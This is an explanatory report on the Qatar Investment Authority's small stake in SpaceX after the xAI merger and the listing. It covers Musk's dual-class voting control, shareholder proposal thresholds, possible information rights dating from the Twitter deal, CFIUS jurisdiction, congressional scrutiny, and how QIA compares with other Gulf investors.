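Outside investors hold SpaceX's Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while its Class B shares carry ten. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Musk's voting power after the listing at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks used their full option to buy extra shares, as they later did. The final prospectus gave the same percentages, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026). Before the listing, Musk's voting power was 85.1%, including 350 million Class B shares that he had options to buy. With those shares included, it was 84.4% afterwards.

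Qatar's estimated 7.6 million shares carry 7.6 million of about 64.4 billion votes. Its percentage of the vote is only a fifth of its percentage of the company, because most votes come from Class B shares. Musk has about 7,000 times as many votes as Qatar. If QIA's direct purchases of xAI shares brought its total to ten times the estimate, it would have 0.12% of the vote.

About a fifth of all the votes come from the restricted shares, which Musk can vote now but keeps only if SpaceX meets its targets.

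Qatar also could not gain greater voting power by buying Class B shares. These generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them, and SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. Musk cannot easily give an ally control of his votes, because a binding agreement to do so generally triggers the same conversion.

### The board and shareholder proposals

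Musk owns more than 90% of SpaceX's Class B shares. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a board of eight. All shareholders vote together on the remaining seats, and Musk decides those too because he holds a majority of the combined vote. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive.

The prospectus lists nine directors and senior executives and identifies none of them with QIA. Antonio Gracias, an investor, does have a board seat. His firm, Valor Equity Partners, and its affiliates held about 503 million Class A shares, about 66 times Qatar's estimated holding.

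Shareholders who want to put a proposal to a vote must satisfy three conditions that SpaceX adopted under Texas law:

- They must own shares worth at least $1 million, or 3% of the voting shares.
- They must have held them for at least six months.
- They must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power.

Qatar's holding is worth well over $1 million. But the shareholders other than Musk have less than 18% of the votes combined, so nobody can solicit holders of 67% of the votes without including him. Musk can also defeat any proposal that needs an ordinary majority by opposing it.

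Shareholders need 50% of the voting shares to call a special meeting and 3% of all shares to sue on the company's behalf. A 3% holding was worth about $52 billion at the price on 4 December 2026, and Qatar's estimated holding is about 2% of that amount.

### What Qatar may have learned as an investor

Confidential information is a more plausible benefit than voting power. The Washington Post reported in November 2022 that large investors in the Twitter purchase had signed confidential agreements on their access to information. People familiar with the terms said that those who had put in $250 million or more had priority. Qatar Holding had put in $375 million, and the Post included the Qatari fund among the investors with greater access.

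The reported rights covered information about Twitter's finances and potentially its users. Investors in private companies often see financial figures that the public does not. Information about users would be far more sensitive, because a government could use it to identify anonymous critics. The agreements have never been published, and Qatar's may have excluded user information.

A Saudi case shows why people worried that foreign shareholders might get user data. In August 2022 a US court convicted a former Twitter manager of concealing payments that Saudi agents had made in exchange for confidential user data. The data leaked through an employee, so the case is evidence that governments wanted it, but not that shareholders received it.

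It is not known whether Qatar kept its rights after the mergers. The rights came from an agreement about X Holdings, and XAI Holdings' agreements with its investors are private. If XAI Holdings granted similar rights, Qatar could have seen an AI developer's confidential figures between March 2025 and February 2026.

The listing removed much of this advantage. SpaceX now publishes its results every quarter, and US disclosure rules generally prevent a listed company from giving important information to selected shareholders first, unless they agree to keep it confidential. The investors' rights agreement described in SpaceX's prospectus dates from August 2020, before Qatar bought into Twitter. The terms described there cover registering shares for resale and include no right to information.

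Informal access is harder to rule out. ProPublica found minutes of a 2021 meeting at which Iqbaljit Kahlon, who ran funds that bought SpaceX stock, promised a potential investor in China that it could visit SpaceX and have a chance to interview its chief financial officer. A lawyer for Kahlon's firm, Tomales Bay Capital, said its investors had received only fund financials, including quarterly valuations. Investors may have received less than Kahlon offered.

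### The value of future money

A small shareholder can still matter to a company that expects to need its money again. If an AI developer raises billions of dollars every few months, its managers have a reason to listen to funds that can invest large sums. QIA had invested in the Twitter purchase and, by January 2026, had also joined several of xAI's funding rounds.

SpaceX may well need more outside money. Its capital spending reached $18.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Caixin. The listing raised about $86 billion, which would cover less than five quarters of spending at that rate, not counting the company's income.

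But a fund has little leverage if others are ready to replace it. Bloomberg reported that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) and the Kuwait Investment Authority had each ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion of stock in SpaceX's listing. Institutions wanted more shares than they could get, so SpaceX could have done without QIA's order.

xAI was probably more dependent on its backers before it joined SpaceX. Humain, an AI company backed by PIF, put $3 billion into the $20 billion round of January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That was 15% of the money. QIA joined the same round, but without knowing how much it paid, nobody can say how much xAI needed it.

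Valor has a closer financial relationship with the company than Qatar does. Besides Gracias's board seat, it has three agreements to lease computing and related equipment to an xAI subsidiary for a total of about $20.2 billion. xAI's work could suffer directly if Valor failed to supply that equipment, whereas SpaceX would lose no money or equipment if Qatar sold its shares.

A small stake also attracts less scrutiny. Under SpaceX's policy on dealings with insiders, its audit committee would have to review any contract worth more than $120,000 with directors, executives, holders of more than 5% of any class of its stock, or their families. QIA is not known to hold close to 5%, so the policy would not require the committee to review, for example, a data centre deal with Qatar. SpaceX might still have to disclose such a deal if it were important enough to investors.

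QIA has described its role as supportive. Mansoor Al Mahmoud, then its chief executive, said at Davos in January 2023 that the fund talked to Musk and Twitter's management about their plan and trusted Musk's leadership. He also said QIA had not asked Musk to tweet less, because it was not involved "to that extent" (Bloomberg, *QIA CEO Says Wealth Fund Trusts Elon Musk's Twitter Leadership*, 2023).

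The interview confirms that QIA had access to Musk, since Al Mahmoud volunteered that the two were in contact. It is weaker evidence that QIA asked for nothing. Al Mahmoud was speaking less than three months after the purchase, in answer to a question about Musk's tweeting, and a state fund has good reason to present itself as passive when American officials are considering whether to review its investments. Musk had also not yet founded xAI, so the answer doesn't show how QIA has behaved towards it.

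### What CFIUS can review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. Its best-known cases involve foreigners taking control of American companies, but a 2018 rule change extended its powers to some minority stakes, including those in businesses that hold sensitive personal data.

For a small holding, the investor's rights matter more than its percentage. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, an Indiana University professor who had worked on CFIUS cases at the State Department, told the Post that the committee would have jurisdiction if an investor had privileges beyond those of an ordinary small shareholder, such as a board observer seat or access to non-public information. She was discussing the Saudi investment, and its terms, as described to the Post, would have met her test. Qatar reportedly had the same level of access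 as the Saudi investor.

CFIUS's regulations are narrower in that access to information brings a minority stake under the committee's jurisdiction only if the information is technical, which excludes figures on a company's financial performance. A right to see Twitter's financial accounts would therefore probably not have given CFIUS jurisdiction by itself, but a role in decisions about users' personal data could have.

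A review would not necessarily have forced Qatar to sell. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, told the Post that the committee could make the parties rewrite investors' information rights. Bauerle Danzman thought a review was unlikely to reverse the takeover.

Today, Qatar's shares appear to carry the same rights as other Class A shares. Such a passive holding would normally fall outside CFIUS's powers over minority stakes, unless a private agreement gave QIA additional rights.

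### The questions in Washington

The political debate began with the Twitter purchase and never focused mainly on Qatar. At the end of October 2022, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, called for a national security investigation because Saudi investors had become the second-largest owners of a major social network. Others pointed to Musk's business ties with China. According to the Press Herald story, Treasury staff were then examining whether they had the authority to open a review, since Musk is a US citizen, and the work had not reached the cabinet secretaries who sit on the committee.

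On 9 November President Biden told reporters that Musk's relationships with other countries deserved to be looked at, though he did not accuse Musk of wrongdoing. CFIUS does not comment on deals it may be reviewing, so its silence does not show whether it took further action. Qatar kept its investment, but any change to its information rights might not have been made public.

Later questions about SpaceX focused on China. After ProPublica reported in 2025 on how SpaceX accepted Chinese money, House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to complain about a lack of transparency at a company that does sensitive military work. ProPublica later wrote that it was unclear whether anyone had acted on the letter. In February 2026, three days after SpaceX acquired xAI, Senator Warren's office (2026) published another letter warning that Chinese investors might gain access to non-public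 information about SpaceX's contracts or supply chain. The letter noted that the Defense Department requires its contractors to identify and reduce the risks of foreign investment.

When SpaceX listed, it barred mainland Chinese and Hong Kong buyers from the offering, citing regulatory and compliance risks, while Gulf state funds placed orders worth billions of dollars. *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms* (Novelly, November 2026) reported that Congress might examine how the military had become so reliant on the company.

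Senators have challenged Qatari investment in media more directly. In December 2025, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked for a CFIUS review of Paramount's bid for Warner Bros., which government funds from Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Abu Dhabi were reportedly helping to finance. *Warren, Blumenthal Raise National Security Concerns Related to Potential Middle Eastern Funding* (Senator Warren's office, 2025) listed access to Americans' personal data and influence over media companies among the risks. The Treasury replied by March, and Senator Warren's office (2026) accused it of dodging a serious review.

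Paramount argued in its defence that the Gulf funds would hold non-voting shares and exercise no control. Senators Cory Booker, Adam Schiff and Warren replied that this did not remove the security concerns, according to TheWrap's *Senators Urge FCC to Prevent Paramount-WB Merger From Closing*.

The same disagreement applies to Qatar and SpaceX, on a much smaller scale. Defenders of a passive stake can point out that Musk controls every vote and that foreign capital helps pay for American AI. Critics can reply that a government may want private information or the goodwill of a company's owner, neither of which requires control. The voting figures support the defenders. The 2022 reporting gives the critics a reasonable case about access for the years when Qatar's shares were private, but a much weaker one since June 2026.

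### Qatar among the Gulf investors

Other Gulf investors have disclosed much larger holdings. CairoScene's *Saudi PIF Discloses $26.38 Billion Stake in SpaceX* (2026) reports that PIF held about 154.15 million SpaceX shares, worth $26.38 billion, at the end of June 2026. That is about 20 times Qatar's estimated holding from Twitter. Ehsan's *Saudi Arabia's Wealth Fund Has 80% of Its U.S. Stock Portfolio* (2026) reports that SpaceX made up 80% of PIF's US stock portfolio by November.

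In 2022, Prince Alwaleed and his company, Kingdom Holding, together became Twitter's second-largest shareholder, behind Musk, according to Fortune (2022). Kingdom Holding owned 0.34% of SpaceX at the time of the listing, and PIF owned 17% of Kingdom Holding, EnterpriseAM reported. Humain's xAI shares also became SpaceX shares, worth up to $4 billion.

| Investor | SpaceX holding | Part of the company | Part of the votes |
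|---|---|---|---|
| PIF | 154.15 million shares (disclosed) | 1.2% | 0.24% |
| Kingdom Holding | About 45 million shares (calculated) | 0.34% | 0.07% |
| Humain | Up to about 30 million shares (calculated) | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| QIA, from Twitter only | About 7.6 million shares (estimated) | 0.06% | 0.01% |

The voting percentages assume that all the holdings are Class A shares. Together, the four have less than 0.4% of the votes. Alphabet has less than 1%, although Reuters' *Alphabet's SpaceX bet grows to $94b* (2026) identified it as by far the largest institutional holder. Saudi Arabia's bigger stake gives it hardly any more control, though it gains or loses much more when the share price moves.

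Some other Qatari money in SpaceX has no known connection to QIA. ProPublica reported that funds linked to Bracket Capital, an investment firm with an office in Qatar, put about $48 million into Tomales Bay's SpaceX funds between 2017 and 2020. Kahlon had told SpaceX's chief financial officer that Bracket had money from the Qatari royal family. The records do not show whether Bracket invested for the family or for another client. They also list AM FIG Cayman Limited, a company with an address in Doha that invested around $10 million in 2020.

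The Bracket investment may have bought a larger part of SpaceX than Qatar's Twitter money eventually did. At SpaceX's 2019 valuation of $33.3 billion, $48 million would have bought about 0.14% of the company, before fees and later dilution. A member of the royal family chairs QIA, but the Bracket money was private wealth from members of that family, so it should be counted separately from the state fund's investment.

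### QIA's stake in Anthropic

QIA also owns part of Anthropic, which competes with xAI. It invested again in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in 2026, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Fortune reported. The size of MGX's holding in xAI is not public.

QIA's investments in rival AI developers look more like a bet on the whole industry than an attempt to influence one company. QIA can profit whichever developer does best, and it loses less if one fails. But a government that wanted good relations with several AI developers might also invest this way, so the pattern doesn't prove that QIA's aims are purely financial.

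Because QIA owns shares in both xAI and Anthropic, each company would also have an ordinary commercial reason to keep its technical plans from QIA. Bauerle Danzman made a similar point about Chinese investors in SpaceX, whose conflicts of interest could become a security problem if they passed information to competitors. There is no evidence that QIA has done this.
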